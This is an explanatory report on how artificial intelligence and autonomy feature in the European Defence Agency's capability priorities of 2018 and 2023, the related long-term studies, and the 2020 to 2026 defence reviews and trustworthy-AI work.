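# Artificial intelligence in the European Defence Agency's Capability Development Plan

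## What the plan is and what makes something a capability priority

The Capability Development Plan (CDP) is a periodic analysis of the military capabilities that European Union member states lack or will need. The European Defence Agency, an EU body in Brussels, draws it up with the national defence ministries. The ministries then approve a short public list drawn from it, the EU Capability Development Priorities. The first plan dates from 2008, and the agency counts four revisions since, in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2023. The current list, from 2023, has 22 priorities.

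Artificial intelligence (AI) appears in both the 2018 and 2023 lists. Whether that makes it a European capability priority depends on what the Agency counts as a capability and what it counts as AI.

### The Agency and its Steering Board

Article 42(3) of the Treaty on European Union tasks the Agency with identifying operational requirements, promoting measures to satisfy them, and helping the Council of the EU evaluate whether military capabilities are improving. The Agency is intergovernmental, so national governments, not the European Commission or the European Parliament, make its decisions.

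Member states take decisions in the Steering Board. The Board consists of the defence ministers and a Commission representative who has no vote, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA Steering Board* (2012). Ministers meet at least twice a year, and senior national officials meet in between. The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, currently Kaja Kallas, heads the Agency. André Denk, the chief executive, runs it from day to day.

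The board's national capability directors, the officials in charge of planning future forces, approved the 2018 list of priorities on 28 June 2018. The board's 27 ministers approved the 2023 list on 14 November 2023, according to defence-industry.eu's *The 2023 EU Capability Development Priorities* (2023).

In a long-term review of its role, the European Defence Agency (2024) described itself as a forum "striving for consensus between its Member States". The lists are probably worded broadly partly because 27 ministries with very different armed forces have to find their own needs in them. The Agency is also small, and the forces and nearly all of the money belong to the member states. Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026) reports that ministers gave the Agency a budget of 78 million euros for 2027. The European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025*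 (2026) estimates all EU spending on defence research and development in 2025 at 17 billion euros.

### What counts as a capability

*The 2023 EU Capability Development Priorities* (2023), the Agency's public brochure on the last revision, defines a capability in a footnote as "the ability to perform actions in order to achieve effects". This differs from the ordinary sense of a thing an army owns, such as a tank or a drone. Planners break that ability down into eight components, usually abbreviated DOTMLPFI: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and interoperability.

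In the evacuation of wounded soldiers, for example, the intended effect is that a casualty reaches a surgeon in time. Armoured ambulances are the materiel, but an army that buys fifty of them does not yet have the capability. It also needs a doctrine on how close to the fighting crews should drive and which casualties they should collect first, a unit that owns the vehicles and answers the calls (organisation), crews who practise under realistic conditions (training), and commanders who can judge when the risk to a crew is worth taking (leadership). It needs medics and drivers (personnel), workshops and field hospitals (facilities) and, if the nearest hospital is another country's, radios and stretchers that work with that country's equipment (interoperability).

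Under this definition, AI is not a capability. Software that finds the safest route to a casualty is part of the materiel, and it changes what the other seven components have to look like. The European Defence Agency says its experts first write papers that define a military problem and the gaps in dealing with it, then identify solutions. This order supports the same conclusion, because AI would normally enter at the second step.

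### How a revision runs

The Agency prepares each revision with its member states, the EU Military Committee (the national chiefs of defence or their representatives) and the EU Military Staff (military experts in the EU's diplomatic service). *The EU Capability Development Priorities* (European Defence Agency, 2018) includes a diagram of the method, which sorts the evidence by how far into the future it extends.

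The short-term strand covers what is missing now. It includes a list of shortfalls between what the EU would need for missions under its Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP) and what member states can supply. It also includes lessons from operations, and for 2023 the Agency drew on the war in Ukraine as well, although it is not an EU operation. Gaps can shrink between revisions. In 2023 the Agency reported progress on air-to-air refuelling and on countering improvised explosive devices, while cyber defence and long-range precision fire on land still needed work.

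In the mid-term strand, the Agency examines national defence plans to see what ministries intend to acquire and where they could do so together. If three countries plan to replace their transport helicopters in the same decade, for instance, there may be a case for one joint programme. This strand is the most directly tied to money because it starts from what governments already intend to do.

The long-term strand covers future warfare and technology. In the 2018 revision, it spanned 2025 to 2040 and included both technological innovation and research. AI fits most naturally into the plan through this strand. There is a slight sign of this in the 2023 brochure, where the Agency cites its long-term assessment, which forecasts an "exponential advance in technology", as a reason to rethink military education and training. Such a forecast is weaker evidence than a shortfall, because planners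 can count missing ambulances but can only estimate what a technology will do for armies in 2040.

There is now also a short-term argument for autonomous systems. *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024) cites the fighting in Ukraine as proof of their operational value.

The European Defence Agency's factsheet on the last revision, *2023 EU Capability Development Priorities* (2023), lists four inputs instead of three because it separates operational lessons from shortfalls. The method is otherwise much the same. Weighing the inputs against each other is a matter of negotiation and military judgement, and neither the 2018 nor the 2023 brochure contains a formula for it.

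### The plan and the published list

On 28 June 2018, the Steering Board endorsed the revised plan and approved the priorities "derived from it". The plan contains the full analysis, and the list of priorities is what member states were willing to support publicly.

The public part of the 2023 plan consists of 22 unranked priorities, a short description of each, and their subdivision into 69 key areas, which specify what member states should develop. Fourteen priorities belong to the five military domains of land, sea, air, space and cyber. The other eight are "strategic enablers and force multipliers", such as military mobility and medical support.

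The full plan is not public. The brochures omit tables of shortfalls and each country's purchasing plans, which governments would have obvious reasons to keep from an adversary. Outsiders can therefore check whether the Agency names AI under a given priority, and in what words, but they can't tell from the list how large a gap planners expect AI to fill or how many ministries pressed for the reference.

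Approval of the list is the first of four phases in what the Agency calls the EU Defence Capability Development Planning System. In the second, groups of national experts write roadmaps for the priorities and look for projects with a good business case. In the third, business cases become programmes, with technical requirements and early advice from industry. Each country is responsible for the fourth phase, execution.

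Several other instruments surround these phases:

- The Coordinated Annual Review on Defence (CARD) is a two-year review, despite its name, in which the Agency compares national plans with the agreed priorities and proposes joint work. Ministers approved the latest one on 17 November 2026, as Nordic Defence Sector reports.
- Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework under the EU treaties in which participating states accept common defence commitments and run joint projects. The Council approved 11 new projects in May 2025.
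- The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for cross-border defence research and development out of the EU budget, with a bonus for PESCO projects. Its most recent round of projects was worth nearly one billion euros in EU funding.
- The NATO Defence Planning Process (NDPP) sets capability targets for NATO's members, which include most EU states. Each country has only a single set of forces for the EU, NATO and its own purposes, so the Agency tries to keep its priorities coherent with NATO's.

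### Research priorities and industrial priorities

The Agency manages two further lists, and both include AI. They are easy to confuse with the capability priorities, especially when an official or a company says only that AI is "a priority" of European defence.

The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA) covers the research that member states want to pursue together. It draws on the work of the Agency's Capability Technology Groups, or CapTechs, which now number 15. In these groups, national experts, companies and research institutes divide each field into "technology building blocks", each with a roadmap and project ideas. The European Defence Agency's *OSRA Technology Building Blocks* lists more than 130 of them. Some concern AI directly, such as the use of AI and big data to support decision-making. Others, such as navigation without satellite signals, may or may not involve AI.

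A European Defence Agency brochure on the research agenda describes two approaches. Under "technology push", researchers propose technologies that look promising. Under "capability pull", planners start from an operational requirement and identify the technologies needed to meet it. Capability pull connects the research agenda to the CDP, but success is still judged differently in each. A research project on navigation without satellites succeeds if a vehicle finds its way across a test range. The corresponding capability exists only when armed forces can evacuate casualties under jamming, with trained crews and a doctrine for doing so.

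In practice, research topics can also appear among the capability priorities. One OSRA building block covers autonomous guidance, navigation and control and "decision-making techniques for manned and unmanned systems". The same words appear in the 2018 capability priorities, under a heading for innovative technologies, so in at least this case member states approved a research topic as though it were a capability.

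The Key Strategic Activities (KSA) are technologies and industrial abilities that the European Defence Agency (2021) describes as "must-have", because without them Europe could not produce the defence equipment it needs. Agency staff choose topics from the capability and research priorities, also taking account of CARD. They then draft a report, consult member states and industry on it, and submit the final version to the Steering Board. According to the agency's *Key Strategic Activities*, the board receives these reports "for notification". This is a lighter procedure than the approval it gives to capability priorities. One report covers AI and big data. The reports address dependence on foreign suppliers, which would remain a concern even if every European army already had all the AI it wanted.

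### AI, autonomy and unmanned systems

Neither the 2018 nor the 2023 brochure defines AI. The European Defence Agency's closest thing to a definition is in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by a volunteer working group from industry, universities and some defence ministries. The paper adopts the definition in the EU's AI Act, which follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

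The group borrowed only the wording of the AI Act's definition, since the Act does not apply to systems for exclusively military use. The group also thought the definition incomplete for defence, where doctrine matters and an adversary is trying to make the system fail. The white paper does not commit member states to anything, so it is only a guide to how the Agency's experts use the term.

In its 2024 action plan, the European Defence Agency acknowledges that there is no consensus on what "autonomy" means, and that NATO and the US Department of Defense, among others, define it differently. The agency prefers to treat autonomy as a continuum, in which a system may perform some tasks without direct human control and leave others to an operator. An unmanned system is simply one with nobody on board, and most of those now in service still need one operator for each machine, according to the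 action plan.

The casualty vehicle shows that a system can be unmanned without being autonomous, and autonomous without using AI. Suppose an army replaces its ambulance crew with a small tracked vehicle that a soldier steers by camera and radio from a kilometre away. The vehicle is unmanned, but it has almost no autonomy and need not contain any AI. If it instead drives back by itself along stored coordinates, stopping whenever a sensor detects an obstacle, it performs that task without direct control. But it may only be following rules that an engineer wrote, which the white paper's definition of AI excludes. The vehicle uses AI only if it has something like a trained vision model to tell tall grass from a wall, and picks its own way around. AI without an unmanned vehicle is just as common. For example, a program that recommends to a logistics officer how to load transport aircraft may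 well be AI.

The 2023 brochure has separate terms for remotely piloted aircraft, unmanned vehicles and autonomous vehicles, but the Agency does not always keep to these distinctions. The action plan includes armed remotely piloted aircraft among the "goals for autonomous system" that it draws from the capability priorities. Counting every drone on the list as evidence of a commitment to AI would considerably overstate that commitment.

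"Emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) is an even wider term. It covers technologies that the Agency expects to change how forces fight, including AI, quantum systems and new materials. The Agency reports that the first study it ordered under its framework contract on EDTs and air superiority was on AI in air combat. But the maritime surveillance key area in the 2023 priorities includes data-fusion centres with "supporting tools based on EDTs" and does not mention AI, although AI is the most likely candidate for such tools.

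## How the 2018 and 2023 priorities treat AI and autonomy

Between 2018 and 2023, AI moved from a list of promising technologies into the descriptions of particular military tasks. It appears in two of the 11 priorities of 2018 and eight of the 22 of 2023. No priority in either year has AI in its title.

### AI as an innovative technology in 2018

Ten of the 2018 priorities concern a military domain or a familiar function such as logistics. The eleventh, "cross-domain capabilities", covers things that would help the EU reach its "level of ambition", its term for what it wants its forces to be able to do. One part of this priority is about "innovative technologies for enhanced future military capabilities". Its first example is AI, followed by unmanned systems, remotely operated or autonomous medical systems, automated guidance and navigation, decision-making techniques, multi-robot control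 and advanced materials.

The European Defence Agency introduces these examples with "such as" and does not rank them, so AI may come first for no particular reason. The Agency also does not explain what armed forces should use AI for. A ministry could have justified almost any AI project under this priority, or followed it without AI by developing a new kind of armour.

The other mention of AI is in the priority on military aviation, which lists it with digitalisation, automation and connectivity as forces changing civil air traffic management. Military aircraft share European airspace with airliners, so air forces have to adapt their command and communications equipment to whatever civilian authorities introduce. The priority treats AI as an outside pressure and aims to maintain military access to the airspace.

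Under cyber defence, the Agency lists "autonomous cyber response systems" as a research topic. Such a system might disconnect an infected computer from the network without waiting for an operator. The Agency does not mention AI there or under "information superiority", where it names cloud computing, tools for managing big data and software-defined radios.

### AI inside eight priorities in 2023

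In the 2023 revision, the Agency dropped both the cross-domain priority and its technology heading. The war in Ukraine had made older needs more urgent. Pugnet reported in *EU Revises Defense Equipment Priorities In Light Of Ukraine War* that ministers wanted more conventional equipment and counter-drone tactics. The Agency's announcement of the vote, *EU Defence Ministers agree to prioritise 22 military capabilities* (2023), mentions autonomous underwater vehicles but not AI.

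Even so, the European Defence Agency wrote AI into more of the priorities than in 2018:

| 2023 priority | What AI is for | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Land based precision engagement | More accurate fire and more flexible effects, together with target and fire-control systems | Key area |
| Future soldier systems | Interoperability, together with augmented reality | Introduction |
| Integrated air and missile defence | Better detection, together with new sensors, quantum technologies and data fusion | Introduction |
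| Air transport | Pooling and distributing cargo, and assigning aircraft | Key area |
| Space services | Processing and combining Earth-observation data | Key area |
| Cyber warfare advantage and readiness | "Cognitive superiority" in information warfare and multi-domain operations | Key area |
| Persistent and resilient C4ISTAR (command, communications, intelligence and surveillance) | Shared awareness of the situation and early warning | Key area |
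| Cohesive and well-trained militaries | Training, including simulations of what an adversary might do | Introduction and key area |

AI appears in six of the 69 key areas. The priorities on soldier systems and air defence mention it only in their introductions, so a country could work on all three key areas of air and missile defence without buying any AI.

The entries also differ in how much they would help a planner. Air transport is the most concrete, because the Agency ties AI to a system for managing military air cargo across the EU, and a ministry could write requirements from that. For example, if Spain has a half-empty flight to Poland and Italy has pallets going the same way, software with access to both schedules can put the pallets on the Spanish aircraft. For soldier systems, the Agency only predicts that AI and augmented reality "will support interoperability", without explaining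 how. "Cognitive superiority", which roughly means understanding a situation faster and better than the opponent, is about as vague.

Most of the entries concern interpreting information. The entry on precision engagement brings AI closest to the use of force, listing it alongside target and fire-control systems. The Agency does not propose in that entry that AI should decide when to fire, but the wording does not rule it out.

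### Autonomy appears mostly in other priorities

Five of the 2023 priorities include autonomous machines, and only one of these, air transport, also mentions AI. One of its key areas covers AI that helps to organise cargo flights, and a separate one covers autonomous unmanned cargo aircraft that hand loads over to crewed ones.

In the other four priorities, the machines mostly go where people would be in danger or could not stay for long. Underwater vehicles gather information persistently on and near the seabed, and the Agency wants them to have better navigation, communications, energy and propulsion. Medical robots evacuate casualties, deliver supplies and assess a situation before medics arrive. Small autonomous vehicles or drones enter areas contaminated by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) hazards to look for contamination or carry dangerous material. The exception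 is naval combat, where the Agency calls for ships that integrate "smart weapons and autonomous systems".

The division between AI for information and autonomy for dangerous places is partly a matter of wording. The underwater vehicles may well use AI to navigate. In the air combat priority, the Agency asks for drone swarms and for "wingmen" drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Both would probably need a good deal of autonomy and AI, but the priority mentions neither. Of the 22 priorities, 12 explicitly mention AI or autonomous machines, though more will probably depend on them in practice.

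Counting the word "autonomous" would also produce false positives, because the Agency sometimes uses it to mean that Europe should not depend on others. In 2018, the Agency called for an "autonomous EU capability to test and qualify" equipment, and in 2023 for "autonomous" access to space.

### The long-term studies behind the lists

The Agency commissioned an outside study for the long-term strand of each revision and published a summary, with a notice that the views in it were not the Agency's own.

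*Exploring Europe's capability requirements for 2035 and beyond* (Kepe, Black and colleagues, 2018), from the research institute RAND Europe, drew its requirements solely from a tabletop exercise held in Brussels in June 2017. Military planners and research experts considered what forces would need in imagined future conflicts. The researchers grouped the resulting requirements into seven trends: information sharing, rapid decisions, civil-military cooperation, mobility, cyber operations, non-lethal weapons and enhanced soldiers.

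Only the last of the seven is perhaps a technology. Kepe and colleagues list AI and autonomous systems separately, among 12 technology groups that might enable the seven. They give AI uses such as decision support, intelligence processing and logistics planning. One of the researchers' examples, "remotely operated or autonomous medical systems", reappears almost word for word in the 2018 priorities. The study therefore probably influenced the technology heading in those priorities, although the researchers had kept requirements and technologies apart.

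For the 2023 revision, the Spanish engineering company Isdefe looked at 2040 and beyond. Its findings are in the European Defence Agency's *Enhancing EU Military Capabilities Beyond 2040* (2023). The seven trends this time are:

- competition for cognitive superiority
- connectivity across domains
- long-range and hypersonic weapons, and defences against them
- control of the electromagnetic spectrum
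- energy supply
- space
- the coexistence of "analogue" and "digital" mindsets in the armed forces

AI again appears among the technologies, as one of nine EDTs. The others are robotics and autonomous systems, the internet of things, biotechnology and human enhancement, advanced materials and manufacturing, blockchain, quantum technologies, new space technologies and hypersonic weapons. In its factsheet on the study, *Long-Term Capability Assessment* (2023), the European Defence Agency calls AI one of several "strong candidates" to shape both threats and military capabilities.

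Isdefe expects AI to take over parts of decision-making and to be used in autonomous vehicles, cyber operations, supply, translation and the detection of disinformation. It also warns that AI could help states find each other's strategic weapons, which might unsettle nuclear deterrence. It calls the lack of adequate standards for verification and validation a "critical challenge". Verification and validation mean checking that a system meets its specification and does the job its users need. This is hard to do in the usual way if the system keeps learning or can respond differently to the same input, so Isdefe wants better simulation and rules for certification.

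Isdefe's view of the human role is less consistent. In the chapter on AI, it says that AI systems "must complement and not substitute human action". In a later chapter, on protecting forces, it foresees AI coordinating sensors and automated weapons "to engage potential threats without human intervention". The two statements would be compatible if the second covered only incoming missiles, where a person may have no time to react, but Isdefe does not limit it that way.

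The 2023 list takes some of its wording directly from the study, including a phrase about "cognitively enhanced soldiers", but omits other findings. Isdefe expects AI to manage stocks and predict which spare parts a unit will need, but the logistics priority does not mention AI. Nor does the priority on the electromagnetic spectrum, although the study suggests that AI could help manage crowded frequencies. Planners evidently selected from the study, but the public documents do not show their reasons.

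### Whether AI should have its own priority

The Agency does not explain in the 2023 brochure why it stopped giving technologies a heading of their own. Its definitions suggest a case for the change:

1. A capability is an ability to achieve effects.
2. AI is a means of achieving effects and is not itself an effect.
3. A list of capability priorities should consist of capabilities, with the means described inside them.
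4. AI therefore belongs inside each capability that it serves.

The first premise is the Agency's own definition. The second is consistent with both studies, since RAND Europe treats AI as an enabling technology and Isdefe calls AI-based systems "valuable tools". The third is close to the Agency's description of its priorities as "output-oriented". But the full argument is this report's reconstruction, and the objections below are also this report's analysis, not positions from a published debate over the list.

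The argument does lead to a more useful list. When a technology is listed on its own, as AI was in 2018, a planner can learn that it is important but not what it is important for. Under the 2023 approach, a planner in charge of cargo flights at least knows where to start.

The argument's weak point is its third premise, which the Agency does not apply consistently. Training is one of the eight components of a capability, so by the same reasoning it should appear only within other priorities. Yet "cohesive and well-trained militaries" is a priority of its own. This makes practical sense because tank crews and cyber specialists can share schools, simulators and teaching standards. If a shared component can have its own priority, the definition of a capability does not by itself rule out one for AI. The case for one depends on whether AI creates needs that many capabilities share and that none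 of them will meet alone.

Separate programmes developing AI for artillery fire control, air-defence radar and satellite images would have at least four needs in common. Each would need sensor recordings labelled by experts, secure computers on which to train and run models with classified material, test facilities, and some form of certification that other countries' forces will accept. The artillery programme could pay for all of this itself, but it would have little reason to build anything that also suited air defence.

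The 2023 list covers these needs unevenly:

- **Data** appears in several places, including shared databases for maritime surveillance and a common network for national logistics systems. Each serves its own field.
- **Computing** for AI has no key area, and the cloud computing of the 2018 list is gone.
- **Testing** of European equipment in general was part of the 2018 cross-domain priority. In 2023, the Agency lists a network of test centres only for cyber.
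- **Certification** of AI is missing, although Isdefe called it essential.

Later decisions offer some support for the objection. In November 2026, ministers endorsed eight areas for joint work, including a secure defence cloud, as Nordic Defence Sector reports. A cloud would serve much more than AI, but its selection shows that ministries can see computing as a common need. EU leaders had already named AI explicitly in their 2025 priority areas, which include one for "cyber, artificial intelligence, and electronic warfare", according to the *2025 PESCO Projects Progress Report* (2025).

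The European Defence Agency can work on shared needs without a dedicated priority. In May 2025, the Agency published its white paper on trustworthy AI and a factsheet on a test and evaluation strategy for 2025 to 2035. It also has a separate action plan on AI. These documents lack the standing of the priorities, which ministers approved as the baseline for the EU's other defence instruments.

Euro Prospects' *To Close Its Military Tech Gap* makes the closest published argument for treating defence technology as a common problem. It calls for a binding European "defence technology union" because European forces rely on American systems, from cloud services to AI. The argument concerns who controls the technology, and accepting it would not require changing the capability list.

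Combining the two approaches would probably be better. The uses of AI can stay within the capabilities they serve, while data, computing, testing and certification could form another entry among the strategic enablers, alongside training. Limiting the entry to those needs would also avoid the vagueness of the 2018 heading.

### Human control, reliability and law

Neither list requires a person to approve an attack, sets a standard of reliability for AI or refers to the law of armed conflict. The 2018 list comes closest to a reliability standard when it calls for testing equipment before deployment. The 2023 list comes closest to addressing human control in a key area on digital skills, where the Agency expects personnel to move from "manual" control of systems to "cognitive" supervision of "a complex set of devices". The Agency gives this shift as a reason to train people differently and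 sets no limit on what the devices may do.

The phrase about supervision comes from Isdefe's study, which includes "swarms of autonomous platforms" among the devices to be supervised. Isdefe also warns against relying too heavily on autonomous systems and urges armed forces to develop ways of building trust in automation. The brochure omits both the swarms and the warning.

Planners in 2018 had less to draw on, because Kepe and colleagues expressly left out ethical and legal questions and assumed that forces would follow the rules of the time. Isdefe did raise those questions, and wanted clear rules of engagement and a decision on whether people should be "in the loop", which usually means a weapon waits for approval, or "on the loop", where it acts unless someone stops it.

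The list of priorities does not cover who may authorise an attack by an autonomous ship. The question would fit naturally into the description, because it is a matter of doctrine and doctrine is one component of a capability. But governments need not settle it in a list of things to develop, and its omission does not authorise anything. The unpublished plan or the later roadmaps may cover it.

### The interval between revisions

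Revisions have become less frequent. The first three plans came about three years apart. Ministers approved the 2014 version in November of that year (European Defence Agency, 2017). The next version followed three years and seven months later, in June 2018, and the one after that took another five years and four months, until November 2023.

The evidence behind the 2023 priorities predates their approval. Preparing the list took 18 months, and the tabletop exercises for the long-term study took place in June and September 2022, according to the European Defence Agency's *Beyond 2040* (2023). OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. Neither Isdefe's published summary nor the 2023 brochure mentions generative AI or language models.

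This matters less because most of the AI entries describe a function rather than a technique. "AI-supported" surveillance tools, for example, can include methods that nobody had in 2022. Stable priorities may also be useful, since a ministry cannot redirect a shipbuilding programme every time a better AI model comes out. Kepe and colleagues note that advanced military capabilities can take decades to research, build and field, and might be obsolete by the time forces use them.

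Ministries also have limited influence over the pace. According to figures RAND Europe collected, the 27 countries then in the Agency together spent 8.8 billion euros a year on defence research and development, while Amazon alone spent 14.2 billion on research. Much of what armed forces use will therefore come from civilian companies working to their own schedules.

The judgement about where AI is useful goes out of date faster. If software for predicting spare-parts needs proves useful in 2027, the logistics priority will still not mention it. Other instruments can respond sooner. CARD runs every two years, and in 2025 the European Defence Agency added the leaders' nine Priority Capability Areas to its work while continuing to implement the 22 priorities. But neither changes the wording of the priorities. A short update of the technology references every two years, perhaps alongside CARD,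 would solve most of the problem without reopening all 22 priorities.

The European Defence Agency's web page on the process, *Priority setting*, gives no date for the next revision. If the interval were as long as the last one, the next list would appear in spring 2029.

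## What the defence reviews found about AI in national plans

The CARD reviews, which compare national plans with the agreed priorities, contain little about AI. The 2020 review included AI as a research topic and the 2024 review included it as an area for joint research, but none of the eight possible joint projects that ministers endorsed in 2026 has AI in its title. Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 report gives the number of countries that have plans for military AI.

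### How a review works

The Council launched a trial run in May 2017, and four full cycles have followed, ending in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The European Defence Agency's *Results of First Coordinated Annual Review on Defence* (2020) sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The Agency collects what ministries have already reported, including their spending plans and their progress on the capability priorities. The EU's diplomatic service and the EU Military Staff help with this.
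2. Agency staff meet each ministry separately to check and complete the information, using NATO planning data where relevant.
3. They combine the national answers into an "aggregated analysis" of trends in spending, planning and cooperation.
4. Where several national plans point to the same need, they draft a collaborative opportunity, meaning a possible joint project.
5. Defence ministers receive a report with findings, recommendations and the selected opportunities, which the Agency follows up in the next cycle.

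In the latest cycle, the European Defence Agency planned to compile the findings from its national talks by May 2026 and submit the report that November.

Suppose three countries report that they will replace their short-range air-defence radars around 2030. In the separate talks, the Agency learns that two would accept the same model and the third has already signed a contract. It might then propose a joint purchase for the two and shared maintenance for all three. The ministries would still decide whether to go ahead.

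### What the Agency can observe

The Agency sees what ministries declare, mainly their plans, their budgets and the forces they offer for EU operations. In the example, it would see three purchases for air defence. If the new radars use a trained model to tell drones from birds, the radar's price includes the model, and the budget may not mention AI. A country that buys a lot of AI inside ordinary equipment could therefore look less interested in it than one with a small research project called "AI for defence". Plans and budgets also do not show whether the software works well enough for soldiers to rely on it.

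The European Defence Agency's *2020 CARD Report* (2020) acknowledges that a clear match between a national plan and an EU priority does not prove that the priority influenced the plan. Most of what ministries were doing fell within the 2018 priorities, but the Agency found "no evidence" that the priorities were already a "key reference" for national planners. NATO's targets seemed to be their main multilateral guide. In 2024, the Agency reported "growing alignment" with the 2023 priorities, but this may not reflect the EU's influence either, since a ministry that buys air defences because NATO asked for them will also appear aligned with the EU's priorities.

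### AI as supporting research in 2020

The first full review produced 55 opportunities for developing capabilities and 56 for research and technology (R&T). Of the 55, 17 were on land and only three in cyberspace, according to the defence publication Janes. The Agency recommended concentrating on six focus areas:

- main battle tanks
- soldier systems
- patrol ships
- defences against drones and other aerial threats
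- defence in space
- military mobility

The report lists AI first among the research options related to the six areas, ahead of cyber defence, new sensors, materials, propulsion, and unmanned systems and robotics. The order may mean nothing, but the list shows that the European Defence Agency thought AI would support the six areas. In its factsheet on the review, the Agency explicitly links AI to only one area, aerial threats, where it mentions AI alongside advanced radar and weapons as possible subjects for cooperation.

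The same factsheet is much more specific about equipment. Eighteen countries together operated more than 4,000 battle tanks. Replacing or upgrading tanks was a short-term priority for seven countries and a medium-term one for eight, and 11 were interested in cooperating. Even for satellite navigation and timing, a field with little investment, the Agency counted 17 countries with programmes. The factsheet gives no such figure for AI. The Agency may not have had one, because software inside other equipment is harder to count than tanks.

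Little money was also left for new joint work of any kind, because ministries had already committed most of their funds to national programmes until the mid-2020s. They had done little about the areas for cooperation identified in the trial run. The Agency found them more willing to join multinational projects that supported their national plans, delivered faster or more cheaply than a national solution, and benefited their own industry. It would often be hard to promise faster delivery from an AI research project, since there may be nothing to deliver for years.

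Ministers approved the second report in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The European Defence Agency found that the extra money governments had announced could fill long-standing gaps. Its online summary of that review focuses on preparing for large-scale war and does not mention AI.

### A research opportunity of its own in 2024

AI became a collaborative opportunity in its own right in the third review. The European Defence Agency's *2024 CARD report* (2024) contains 18 opportunities in three groups:

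| Group | Opportunities |
|---|---|
| Capability development (10) | Air and missile defence; electronic warfare; loitering munitions; a next-generation combat ship; soldier equipment; long-range precision strike and artillery; future ground combat systems; underwater surveillance and seabed protection; air transport; space services |
| Research and technology (4) | Autonomous systems; AI; quantum technologies; space technologies |
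| Operational (4) | Strategic sea and air lift; satellite communication; command and information systems; satellite-based ground observation |

The Agency started with a much larger set of overlaps between national plans. It assessed them for urgency, maturity, relevance to EU and NATO priorities, and effect on European industry, and kept those that had attracted the most interest from member states. AI's inclusion is better evidence of demand than its appearance in a long-term technology forecast, because ministries had told the Agency they wanted to work on it together.

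However, they wanted research. The entry on AI lists no product, quantity or delivery date. None of the ten capability entries mentions AI, though two involve machines that might use it. The entry on future ground combat systems includes "autonomous technology", and the underwater entry describes unmanned vessels that search for mines and submarines.

The AI entry is mostly about obstacles. Armed forces have to be able to trust AI, researchers need shared "data spaces" of military data, and AI-based systems need testing, validation, certification and common standards. The entry on autonomous systems has a similar list and adds that Europe needs a taxonomy of such systems. Working out how to test a system that learns is partly a technical problem, although the Agency calls testing and certification "non-technical challenges".

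When ministers approved the report in November 2024, member states also signed letters of intent (political commitments to work together) in four areas: air and missile defence, electronic warfare, loitering munitions and the European Combat Vessel. All four areas came from the capability group, so no letter covered AI.

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it has a target. By January 2026, 18 EU countries had agreed to buy and develop such weapons together, according to *Shelter from the swarm* (2026), an issue of the European Defence Agency's magazine. Munitions suit this kind of agreement because countries can combine their orders. Countries can't order AI itself in the same way, although ministries could have signed a letter about sharing test data or recognising each other's certificates.

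The four agreements may still involve AI, even though there is no letter on AI itself. Some loitering munitions may use AI to recognise targets, and a large joint purchase could bring more of it into European armies than a research project would. But the agreement on loitering munitions is a commitment to the weapon, and the Agency's description of it does not mention AI.

### Work on trust, data and certification

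The Agency was already working on these obstacles under its AI Action Plan. The plan grew out of papers for the Steering Board, according to Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a meeting of more than 230 experts from 20 member states. The Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI is part of the same plan.

The white paper recommends generating synthetic recordings where real ones are scarce and measuring how closely they resemble real conditions. It also calls for "frugal" models, which need less data. A more ambitious plan is the European Defence Artificial Intelligence Data Space, through which defence authorities would exchange sensitive data without relying on American technology. Digital Watch's *EU plans a secure military data space by 2030* reports that the EU aims to have it fully working by 2030.

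To build trust, the white paper's contributors want evaluations that use realistic operating conditions and do not favour any one product. They also propose a standard method for evaluating generative AI in tasks such as mission planning, where a fabricated fact could send a unit to the wrong place.

Certification is harder because military AI may have to change quickly. If an enemy starts covering its vehicles with a new kind of netting, a drone's recognition software might no longer find them. Engineers could retrain the model overnight, but the certificate would apply only to the old version. Repeating the full approval process might take months, and skipping it would put an untested model into combat.

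The white paper proposes "incremental qualification", in which engineers test each update in controlled stages before gradually introducing it into missions. It also recommends more "runtime assurance", meaning checks on a system while it operates, with people overseeing situations that the system may handle badly. Guidance from the EU's civil aviation safety agency could be a starting point, although it would need changes for military aircraft and weapons.

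Defence ministries approved a version of the white paper in December 2024, according to its version history. Staff of Airbus, Thales and MBDA helped write it. They know the engineering well but have an interest in rules that their companies can meet. Most of the recommendations are for frameworks that somebody still has to develop, so the paper gives ministries a fairly detailed list of work, but a company cannot yet use it to certify a product once for several armies.

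### Who pays for the research

The 2024 opportunity for AI was in research, so it depends on a small and very uneven part of defence spending. The European Defence Agency expected total defence R&T spending to grow from 4 billion euros in 2023 to 5 billion in 2024. That would be about 1.5% of the 326 billion euros it expected member states to spend on defence that year, below the 2% benchmark they agreed in 2007.

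Two member states, which the Agency does not name, accounted for more than 80% of declared R&T spending. On the 2024 estimate, the other 25 together declared at most about 1 billion euros. Some countries may record research under another heading, but a gap this large still suggests that many ministries have little money of their own for a joint AI project.

Collaborative research was growing faster. The Agency expected spending on it to rise from 359 million euros in 2023 to 484 million in 2024 and more than 600 million in 2026, partly because of the European Defence Fund. The 2023 figure was about 9% of all defence R&T spending, so countries still did most of their research alone.

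None of these figures separates AI from other research, so they show the total funding AI projects competed for, not the amount they received. The amounts are also small by international standards. The United States invested 138 billion euros in defence innovation in 2024, according to Euronews' *Can AGILE boost the EU's defence readiness?* (2026), while EU countries spent 13 billion on defence research and development, which includes R&T.

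### The eight opportunities of 2026

On 17 November 2026, ministers endorsed a shorter list. The European Defence Agency divides it into two groups:

- Five opportunities concern equipment for land, air and sea: cruise missiles, long-range rocket artillery, modular and interoperable unmanned ground vehicles, layered defences against drones, and long-range air-defence interceptors.
- Three concern strategic enablers, which are too large for one country to develop and support alone: space-based early warning and tracking, a secure defence cloud, and strategic air transport.

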